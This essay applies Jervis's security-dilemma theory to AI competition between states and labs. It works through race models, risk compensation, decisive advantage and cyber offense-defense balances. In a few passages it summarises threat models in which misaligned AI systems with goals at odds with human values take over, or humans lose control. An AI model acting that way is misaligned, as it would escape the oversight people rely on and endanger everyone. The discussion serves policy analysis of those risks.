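# Telling AI Safety Work from Capability Work: The Security Dilemma in AI Rivalry

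## Jervis's security dilemma and the conditions that ease it

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The term comes from international relations. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) traces the basic idea to writings by John Herz in 1950 and Herbert Butterfield in 1951. The dilemma helps explain why states with compatible goals still arm against each other and sometimes go to war. No world government enforces promises between states, so each state must protect itself, and its neighbors cannot be sure what its new regiments or warships are for.

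The same suspicion can arise between the states and companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their work makes AI systems more capable, and some aims to keep those systems under control. A government that sees a rival hire researchers and buy computer chips may not know which kind of work they are for. The older literature on weapons helps with this problem, especially *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). He argued that rivals find restraint easier when defense has the advantage over offense and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

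People can often make themselves safer without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. States seldom have such harmless options. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany started building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat. They often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

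### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two simple games show why such rivals may fail to hold back. In each, players A and B choose whether to cooperate (for states, not arm) or defect (arm). The tables rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking before B's.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

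A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets its first choice instead of its second; if B defects, A gets its third instead of its fourth. The same is true for B, so both defect and get their third choice, although both would have preferred their second. Trust doesn't help in a single round, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does best by defecting. Cooperation can be the better choice only if the game repeats indefinitely.

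The assurance game, which Jervis calls by its other name, the stag hunt:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In Rousseau's story, hunters who stay at their posts can trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone's first choice is mutual cooperation, so nobody wants to exploit the others. But a hunter will still chase a rabbit if he expects the others to, because he would rather have a rabbit than stay at his post and get nothing.

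The better choice therefore depends on how likely the other side is to cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 4 to a player, defecting alone 3, mutual defection 2, and cooperating alone 1, and let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and defecting yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cooperation pays when *p* is above one half. If cooperating alone is catastrophic, worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to nine tenths. A starving hunter, for example, will defect even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. These values are only illustrative, but they support Jervis's emphasis on the fear of being exploited, which drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else.

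Jervis found a similar ranking in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built a line, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

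Whether two rivals are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on what kind of state each believes the other to be. Glaser uses the word "greedy" for states that would expand for reasons other than security. A state that seeks only security has assurance-game preferences when it faces another such state. When it faces a greedy state, taking ground from that state helps it protect itself, so its preferences become those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of Glaser's game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should not change with the type of opponent, and he concedes that a more adequate treatment needs a game over several periods. The distinction still matters for policy. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, whereas a country facing an insecure state has to reckon with the security dilemma.

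Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from it, lose less if the other side fails to cooperate, gain less from exploiting the other side, or have stronger expectations that the other side will cooperate. Inspection can strengthen those expectations, as can dividing one large bargain into many small ones, because each side then sees how the other behaves before it has much to lose. He adds that these measures don't resolve the central problem, which is that an increase in one state's security reduces another's. Whether it must do so depends on his two conditions.

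### The offense-defense balance

Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates two questions. The first is whether a state needs to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second, which matters in a crisis, is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

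The dollar test bears mainly on arms races. Suppose fifty cents of spending offsets a dollar, and one state adds $100 million to its forces. Its neighbor can restore its own security with $50 million. If that alarms the first state, it can respond with $25 million, and the exchange dies away after the two have spent about $200 million in total. If it instead takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, the responses run to $120 million, $144 million and $173 million, and keep growing. The figures are made up, but they follow Jervis's reasoning that when defense has the advantage, each response is smaller than the move that provoked it.

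In a crisis, the chance of war depends partly on whether it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a state that thinks war is coming has reason to start it, even if it didn't want war. States that expect wars to be short and decisive are also more likely to arm early, line up allies in advance and read ambiguous signs as hostile. If waiting is better, a state that fears an attack prepares to defend itself, and several states can do that at once without harming each other.

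Technology and geography are the main factors in whether offense or defense has the advantage. Oceans, rivers and mountains favor the defender. Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbors' also favored the defender, because it complicated supply for any attacker, including Russia. Although there is no defense against nuclear weapons, Jervis counts their effect as equivalent to a defensive advantage because each side can cheaply protect its ability to retaliate, whatever the other builds.

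Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense matter as much as the balance itself. Bismarck's quick victories convinced European statesmen that offense had the advantage, so before 1914 they armed, made alliances and planned to mobilize on that assumption. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defense. After the war, Britain and France expected defense to keep the advantage and adopted a more relaxed posture. This would have suited a Germany content with its position, but Hitler's Germany was not, and it invested in ways to break the stalemate.

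### Distinguishability

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell one kind of activity from another. Jervis gives it more weight than the offense-defense balance. An advantage for the defense can only soften the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly abolishes it, because a state can then protect itself without gaining any power to attack. If defense is at least as strong as offense, he expects this difference to bring three benefits.

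States that are content with the status quo can identify one another by the forces they buy, which would not satisfy an aggressor. Fewer conflicts then start from the mistaken belief that the other side wants to expand.

Aggressors also give warning, because a state must develop and deploy offensive weapons before it can attack. This usually takes time and is hard to hide, so its neighbors need not stay heavily armed in the meantime. Statesmen do judge intentions by armaments. In January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler's arms program was defensive, Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully and asked what further arms were for. Such judgments can also be wrong. States underestimate how much they menace others, so they may mistake a frightened neighbor's reaction for aggression, which deepens the dilemma.

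The remaining benefit is that states can agree to ban offensive weapons alone and keep the means to protect themselves. Jervis finds few treaties that come close to this. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left each side better able to defend than to attack. His other example is the treaty that limited anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs. Jervis classes missile defenses for cities as offensive, even though they look defensive, because when peace rests on the threat of retaliation, a state that could shield its population could attack without fearing a response.

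Glaser found a gap in Jervis's account. Jervis had suggested that states tend to assume the worst when offensive and defensive forces look the same. Glaser calls this logically flawed, because a neighbor's arms buildup then carries no information about its motives, and a rational observer should keep whatever opinion it held before. He takes a better explanation from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which starts from how secure the observer thinks the builder feels. If the builder may already have felt safe, its new weapons are some evidence of greed, and suspicion can grow without anyone making a mistake.

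### Four worlds

Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning | Doubly stable |

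In the doubly dangerous world, contented states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what one has. Europe before the First World War, with its arms races and competitive mobilizations, comes closest to this world, though no period fits it completely. Jervis admits, however, that his theory cannot easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without fighting. In a nuclear version, each side would rely on vulnerable missiles that could destroy the other's missiles on the ground.

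The security dilemma is weaker but still operates when offensive and defensive postures look alike and defense has the advantage. Jervis thinks most of history fits this case: fortifications make attack hard, but the armies and mobile guns that support them could also be used to attack. The kinds of weapons a state buys are therefore weak evidence of its intentions, and the amount it spends is better evidence. But a heavy spender may be frightened rather than aggressive, and a neighbor that wrongly assumes aggression and confronts it will create the conflict it feared.

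Jervis has no historical case in which offense is strong and offensive and defensive postures are distinct, only a hypothetical one. In it, both superpowers rely on missiles carried by submarines, and techniques for hunting submarines have become very effective. A state could then show goodwill by not hunting the other's submarines. Jervis doubts many would, because a government that knows it will never attack finds it hard to believe its submarine-hunting program frightens anyone.

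The doubly stable world needs both conditions. Contented states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves when they do. Jervis says Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been such a world if its leaders had understood their technology, since France and Germany could both have made their frontiers very hard to cross. He therefore uses the same years to illustrate both the worst world, because of what statesmen believed, and the best, because of what their weapons could do. This fits poorly with his remark earlier in the article that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914. There is a strong case that leaders misjudged the balance between offense and defense, but a much weaker one that observers at the time could have told whether another state's posture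 was offensive or defensive.

### Weapons that serve both purposes

The main objection to this argument is that most weapons can be used for both attack and defense. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit or prohibit "offensive" weapons and failed (Lynn-Jones 2001, *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*). That year, the Germans even claimed that French forts were offensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the wars, remarked that whether a weapon counted as offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at." France's foreign minister thought the only way to classify arms was to ask what the country holding them intended. That would defeat the purpose, which was to learn a country's intentions from its arms.

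Jervis also describes weapons that are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Tanks led the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but a concentrated French armored reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Anti-aircraft weapons seem purely defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses over the battlefield. Aggressors also need defenses to guard one frontier while they attack across another. Glaser lists four reasons why states content with the status quo sometimes need offensive weapons: offense may be far cheaper than defense, the state may have promised to protect allies, it may have to retake lost territory, or the threat of a counterattack may help deter an attack.

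Some weapons can still be classed as mainly offensive or defensive. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered the skeptics of the time that practical people can recognize clear cases on either side of a blurred line. Forts cannot occupy a neighbor's land, and most nations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack. Lynn-Jones adds bridging equipment, which is useful mainly for crossing rivers inside enemy territory. Jervis's treatment of the tank also suggests a test, which is whether a state would still want the weapon if its rival had none. France would have needed tanks only if Germany had them, whereas Germany would have needed them regardless, because nothing else offered a chance of breaking the French lines.

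Lynn-Jones agrees that weapons are often hard to classify, but argues that offense-defense theory does not depend on classifying them. It depends on relative cost, meaning how much a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. To show that this could in principle be measured, he imagines a yearly exercise at the U.S. Army's training center in California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander gets a larger and larger sum to spend in the same way, until the attack succeeds in, say, 70 or 90 percent of trials. The sum the attacker needs is the measure, and finding it does not require classifying any weapons. In 1998 Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, gave a similar definition that also compares whole forces: the ratio of the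 cost of the forces an attacker requires to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

The reply works for the offense-defense balance but does less for distinguishability, because an observer still needs some evidence of a rival's intentions. If contented states have several good reasons to buy offensive arms, a single purchase proves little. The rival's posture, meaning its overall pattern of investments and deployments, is better evidence. A country with strong forts, fixed guns and a small army poses little threat, however one classifies any single gun. Lynn-Jones gives the example of the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, which proclaimed a defensive military doctrine to reduce tensions with the West. Yet he also writes that it is unclear whether any state has ever successfully used a defensive posture to signal peaceful intent. If no state can, or if others misread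 the signal, the theory becomes less relevant to policy.

Lynn-Jones reports that several other critics tested versions of the theory against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars and concluded that it failed. Another complaint is that the theory is circular. If "offensive advantage" just means that conquest is easy, the claim that offensive advantage makes war more likely is unsurprising. Lynn-Jones concludes that scholars should stop looking for a single balance and accept that they have several related theories, each with its own definitions and predictions. Greater offensive advantage may also not always be worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and argues that their welfare is U-shaped, falling as offensive advantage grows and later recovering. The states in the model still do best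 under a strong defensive advantage, but contrary to what other writers have assumed, their welfare does not decline steadily from there.

### The terms for AI

If the scheme carries over to AI, capability work corresponds to offense and safety work to defense. Capability work is research, training and engineering that aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work is research, testing and engineering that aims to keep AI systems under control and prevent them from causing catastrophe. Both definitions depend on purpose, which an outsider cannot see directly, so the French foreign minister's difficulty applies here too.

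Training produces an AI model by giving it large amounts of data or tasks and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, so that its results improve slightly each time. Inference is running the model after training, whether to answer a single question or to work through a long task. A frontier developer is an organization that trains the most capable models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These three are companies or parts of companies, while Jervis wrote about states.

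## What counts as offense and defense in an AI rivalry, and which has the advantage

In a short forum note, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Alex Ray tries applying Jervis's ideas of offense and defense to AI. He replaces offense with AI capabilities, roughly the ability to use AI systems to take strategically powerful actions. He replaces defense with AI safety, roughly the condition that the systems people control and use don't threaten a catastrophe. The advantage belongs to whichever of the two gives a strategic gain to organizations that invest disproportionately in it. Combining this with whether the two can be told apart gives an AI version of Jervis's four worlds.

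| | Capability work has the advantage | Safety work has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A strategic dilemma, but rivals may still settle into an equilibrium without conflict |
| **Postures differ** | No security dilemma; organizations that openly pursue capabilities give warning, which leaves room to negotiate | Doubly stable |

Ray thinks we are in the doubly dangerous world if the analogy fits, but he is not sure it does. He sees a number of mismatches with the original theory and concludes that the comparison is interesting but "not really a valuable strategic insight." He also has trouble imagining how safety work would bring a strategic advantage. It might attract recruits, public support and partners, but an organization could attract all of these just by seeming to care about safety.

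Ray also frames the offense-defense balance differently from Jervis, whose dollar test measures what it costs to offset a rival's forces. Ray asks which investments leave an organization ahead. The difference matters because safety work offsets very little of a rival's capability work. If a rival builds a system that can shut down power grids, a state can't protect its own grid by controlling its own AI better. It would have to respond with capabilities of its own, or with protections such as hardened networks, which few people would call AI safety. Capability work therefore has the advantage on Jervis's test almost by definition, which suggests that the problem lies in treating safety work as defense and capability work as offense.

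### Where the mapping fits badly

Safety work protects a developer from the failure of its own system, and if that failure would be a catastrophe, it protects the developer's rivals too. A French fort on the German border, by contrast, protected France and did little for Germany. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), includes the shared risk of catastrophe in a model of two states that race to deploy a risky technology. If either causes a disaster, both get −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e*, the enmity between them, is how much each minds the other winning.

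So a rival normally has reason to welcome safety work, and even to fund it. But each developer bears the full burden of its own caution and receives only part of the benefit, so both tend to do too little. A state that builds forts doesn't face this problem, because it keeps the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the hazard each developer imposes on the others as one component of the pressure to race, separate from the contest for the prize and the discounting of later benefits.

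Some failures mainly hurt the developer. When the American military moved quickly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Stafford and colleagues find that rivals still cut corners when failures mainly hurt the developer, because each wants to avoid losing.

A rival may have less reason to welcome safety work if that work succeeds. A government that doubts it can control a powerful AI system may hesitate to use it, and reliable control removes that doubt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state's highly capable AI endangers other states whether or not the state keeps control of it. Losing control puts everyone at risk, while keeping control gives the state a tool that directly threatens its peers' survival.

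Stafford and colleagues' model can show when a state's better control of its AI also benefits its rival. Suppose the state keeps control of a system with probability *c*, and is certain to deploy it successfully if it does. The rival's expected loss is (1 − *c*) + *ce*, where *e* is its loss if the state succeeds and 1 is its loss if the state loses control. If *e* is 0.3, raising *c* from 80 to 90 percent cuts the expected loss from 0.44 to 0.37. If *e* is 0.9, the same improvement cuts it only from 0.92 to 0.91. If *e* were above 1, better control would leave the rival worse off. Stafford and colleagues rule this out by assumption, arguing that two hostile leaders might both prefer the other's hegemony to the annihilation of both countries. That seems right for most governments, though a regime that expects a victorious rival to destroy it might see little difference between the two outcomes.

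Like the missile defenses that Jervis classed as offensive, safety work can free a state to act when fear of failure is holding it back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have refrained from fielding for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial improvement in safety could persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remain. But some controls make a weapon somewhat less ready for use. Permissive action links, for example, reduce the risk of unauthorized use by locking a nuclear weapon until the operator enters a code.

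The danger may also come from the AI itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It lists five routes to a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Two involve people or states using AI for domination, or going to war to stop someone else from doing so. The other three need no hostile state. AI systems with goals at odds with human values could take over, rapid disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over power until they had none left.

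Jervis's theory does not account for an adversary that neither side controls. If such an adversary is the main danger, two rivals have more in common than any pair of states in his article, and it matters less which is ahead. Yet the rivalry can make this danger worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably leave less time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their designers intend), draw resources away from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Restraint by two governments may also not be enough. The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

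These mismatches mostly affect the offense-defense half of the analogy. Distinguishability, which was Ray's main interest, is less affected, because a rival will want to know what a developer is working on regardless of who benefits.

### The tradeoff between safety and performance

Economists and political scientists have built models in which developers must choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates one of the simplest, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each developer has capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*. The developer with the highest score wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability *s*.

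Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin *d*. Winning safely is worth 1, seeing the other side win safely is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e* without being overtaken.

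With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.5, and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can be completely safe. If enmity stays at 0.6 and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to about 0.17. Races are dangerous when they are close and enmity is high, and each developer has a private reason to move resources from safety to capability.

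*Information in Risky Technology Races* points out that leading AI labs regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest significantly in safety research, which the 2016 model does not predict. Its explanation is that when the path of development is even moderately uncertain, a small cut in safety no longer reliably wins the race, so even close rivals may decline to race to the bottom. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that small leads in performance greatly raise the probability of winning.

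A rival that is behind can be more dangerous than one that is level. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that badly wants to avoid defeat and has a fair chance of winning with its inferior technology will deploy it before learning to make it safe. If the laggard catches up, it can reach the same performance at less risk and may become more careful. A laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, which is safer for everyone.

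Consistent with this prediction, participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their taste for risk alone could not explain their own. A game only roughly represents how a company's board or a government decides, but the result makes it less likely that the laggard's recklessness is just an artifact of the mathematical model.

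#### How better safety techniques can lead to more risk

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, examine whether companies will deploy safer AI systems if researchers find and publicize a cheap way to make them safer. Companies may not, because of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Drivers with seat belts, for example, may drive a little faster, but they usually keep most of the safety benefit. Competition can push AI developers to give up all of it.

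*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which programmed the app, describes the mechanism with a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company could keep its old performance and be safer. It could also accept more risk for higher performance, and it expects its rivals to make that trade.

A made-up case shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two companies each choose a level of performance, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined performance. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability *k* times its performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster and 0 if there is one, and the loser always gets 0. If company A chooses *x* and company B chooses *y*, A's expected payoff is *x*(1 − *kx*)/(*x* + *y*). When each company chooses its best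 reply to the other, both pick the same performance, and the risk of disaster, *kx*, is one third whatever the value of *k*.

That answer does not depend on *k*. If each unit of performance carries a risk of one in 30, both companies choose a performance of 10. If a breakthrough halves the risk per unit to one in 60, both choose 20, and the chance of disaster is still one third. The answer does depend on how much worse losing is than winning. If the loser keeps a share 1 − *e* of the prize when there is no disaster, the chance of disaster becomes *e*/(2 + *e*), which is 23 percent when *e* is 0.6 and 13 percent when *e* is 0.3.

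The result holds only if the companies have room to increase performance. Suppose current technology limits performance to 25. If a further breakthrough cuts the risk per unit to one in 120, each company would like to choose 40 but can only reach 25, and the chance of disaster falls to 21 percent. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary and reports the same pattern in the app: small safety insights may not improve safety, but safety improves once alignment is easy enough for companies to reach the boundary. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless and already at the boundary, since cautious companies have more room to respond by taking risks.

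Modeling Cooperation considers it possible in the model, but highly unlikely in practice, that a safety improvement would raise the total risk. The improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and a particular formula would have to decide who wins. Stafford and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3 and each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys it before someone has fully mastered the technology. Between about 17 and 20 percent, they deploy it only if they are level with each other. Below about 17 percent, they always deploy it. An improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore raises the overall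 chance of disaster.

The sharp jumps arise partly because states in the model have only three levels of knowledge and a few versions of the technology to choose from, so a tiny change in risk can lead them to choose a very different strategy. With more options, they would probably adjust gradually. The case that safety gains are partly or completely eroded is stronger than the case that they cause a net loss. In both models, very large improvements help, and Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never increases the risk.

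The effect of outside safety work also depends on timing. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a lab that decides how much safety work and capability work to do before outsiders add safety work of their own. The lab can't react, so the outsiders' work reduces risk by its full amount. In reality, labs and outsiders keep responding to each other with some delay, so the effect is somewhere between the two extremes.

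For a rival, this means a safety paper can speed up deployment even if it contains nothing that makes AI systems more capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk similarly sustains perpetual racing between two firms, while high risk rules it out.

#### Which kind of work pays more

In all these models, more safety means lower performance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the computing power and time that safety takes an "alignment tax", and says that companies in the US-China race are choosing to minimize it. Its evidence includes the closure of safety teams at major labs. OpenAI, for instance, disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never gave the team the promised fifth of its computing power. But a company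 can close a team and continue the work elsewhere, so such closures are weak evidence about total spending on safety.

Safety and performance also overlap. Customers want a system that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a developer has commercial reasons to work on that kind of safety. The models apply to the safety work that remains after the developer has done everything that helps it win. For that part, capability work has the advantage in Ray's sense, because it improves the developer's chance of winning while the benefit of safety work is shared. More competitors may strengthen the effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in another 2026 model that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

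### Whether a lead would be decisive

The size of the advantage depends on what the winner gets. In many arms races, each extra weapon is worth less than the last. In their draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) note that one more ship makes little difference if two navies already have a hundred each. The race to invent nuclear weapons was different, because an almost finished bomb has little value compared with a finished one. They think a race for AI able to transform society looks more like the nuclear race, because a system that could improve itself might pull ahead very quickly. They admit that nobody knows how much effort this would take, and that returns to self-improvement might fall off too steeply for it to happen at all.

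Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a state could gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. With "subnuclear dominance," the state could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a new generation of drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly," it would also escape nuclear retaliation. AI might, for example, locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile shield work. These advantages may not depend on a single breakthrough, since they see superintelligence as a way to speed up every kind of military innovation.

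The political scientist James Fearon rejects the idea of a strategic monopoly in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND volume (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the volume's introduction, he argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared adversary's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defense against the weapons that survive. The attacker cannot test such an operation in the real world, and the defender can add decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a weapon. Even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

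Reliability is so hard to achieve because small chances of failure add up across many launchers. Suppose a state has 200 nuclear launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent, and on average two survive. At 99.9 percent, the chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves a nearly one in five chance of retaliation. This supports Fearon as long as the launchers fail independently. The danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is greatest when launchers can fail together, for example if one flaw in a command system disables every launcher or one new sensor exposes every submarine.

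*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had its first deployment. The scenario is an illustration, not a prediction. It resembles Jervis's hypothetical world of very effective submarine hunting, but here the hunters' advantage comes from general scientific progress, so a rival may see no submarine-hunting program to worry about until late. The scenario leaves out the possibility that a tenfold speedup in research could also help the side that hides submarines.

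Fearon's argument mostly addresses the higher of the two levels. A nuclear deterrent may prevent an invasion, but it works poorly against a rival that dominates trade or quietly disables infrastructure, because a threat to start a nuclear war over such things is hard to believe. Fearon worries more about AI that lets small groups make weapons of mass destruction or subvert societies. In the race models' terms, his argument is a reason to think that *e* is lower than many people fear for states with secure nuclear forces. It does not show that *e* is close to zero, and it is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

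Leaders' beliefs about whether offense or defense has the advantage may matter more than which one actually does, as they did in Europe before 1914. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent may feel an overwhelming need to act.

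#### Whether the winner of a race would benefit

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for part of their argument that AGI would be decisive, but claim that racing is still a mistake. They represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. They object that racing makes catastrophe more likely, including for the winner. If this risk lowers each side's payoff by 1.5 whenever anyone races, racing alone is worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Mutual racing is then worth 0.5 and holding back alone −1.5. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. The figure of 1.5 is invented, but any reduction greater than 1 gives the same result.

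They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is small, or that defeat would be nearly as bad as catastrophe, can still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the disagreement about racing is over these two estimates.

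Supporters of racing also reply that slowing AI down might slow alignment research, because alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and advanced AI could do some of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this argument, and it is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the most capable models. It is a weaker reason to race, because racing gives those researchers less time with each model before the next one replaces it.

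### Cyber operations: one capability for attack and protection

Capability work most plainly serves both offense and defense in computer security. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help an intruder break in. A state that wants to protect its power grid therefore has much the same reason to build such a system as a state that wants to attack a rival's grid.

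Before AI systems had much cyber capability, scholars disagreed about whether it favors offense or defense. Stafford and colleagues note that Saltzman (2013) thought it favored offense and Slayton (2017) thought it favored defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) reconciled the two views with a model in which extra investment shifts the balance toward attackers at first and toward defenders later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender have equally good tools that each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, which leaves the attacker with 100 × *p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws. When the tools are poor and *p* is 10 percent, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 50 percent it has 25. At 90 percent it has only 9 again, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws that the attacker found.

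Better tools eventually favor the defender only if fixes reach the computers that need them. If only half of all machines install each fix, the average machine has 100 × *p*(1 − *p*/2) usable flaws. That number rises from 9.5 to 37.5 to 49.5 as *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, so better tools keep helping the attacker. These numbers are invented too, but the example suggests that the speed of repair matters as much as the quality of the AI. A well-run software company may gain from the same tools that hurt a hospital with old equipment.

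As of early 2026, the answer for AI was still open. In February, Pruet and colleagues listed how much AI will lower the resources needed for cyber threats among the main technical uncertainties in international security, and tied it to the offense-defense balance. The national security experts they interviewed worried that AI could undermine defense with cyberattacks. Brundage expected AI to lower the barriers to cyber warfare dramatically by 2027. These are reasons to expect attackers to gain in the short run, and they fit the rising part of the upside-down U. They are little help in predicting how quickly defenders will catch up. Predicting that would take evidence on how fast owners repair flaws compared with how fast attackers exploit them.

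The balance between cyber offense and defense also affects the wider AI rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects, including through covert cyberattacks. Their proposal relies on sabotage being relatively easy, so it would weaken if AI gave defenders the advantage. Strong attackers could also steal AI research. Stafford and colleagues think that if secrets became impossible to keep, bitter rivals might take fewer risks when level than when one was behind, but laggards previously too weak to compete could become dangerous.

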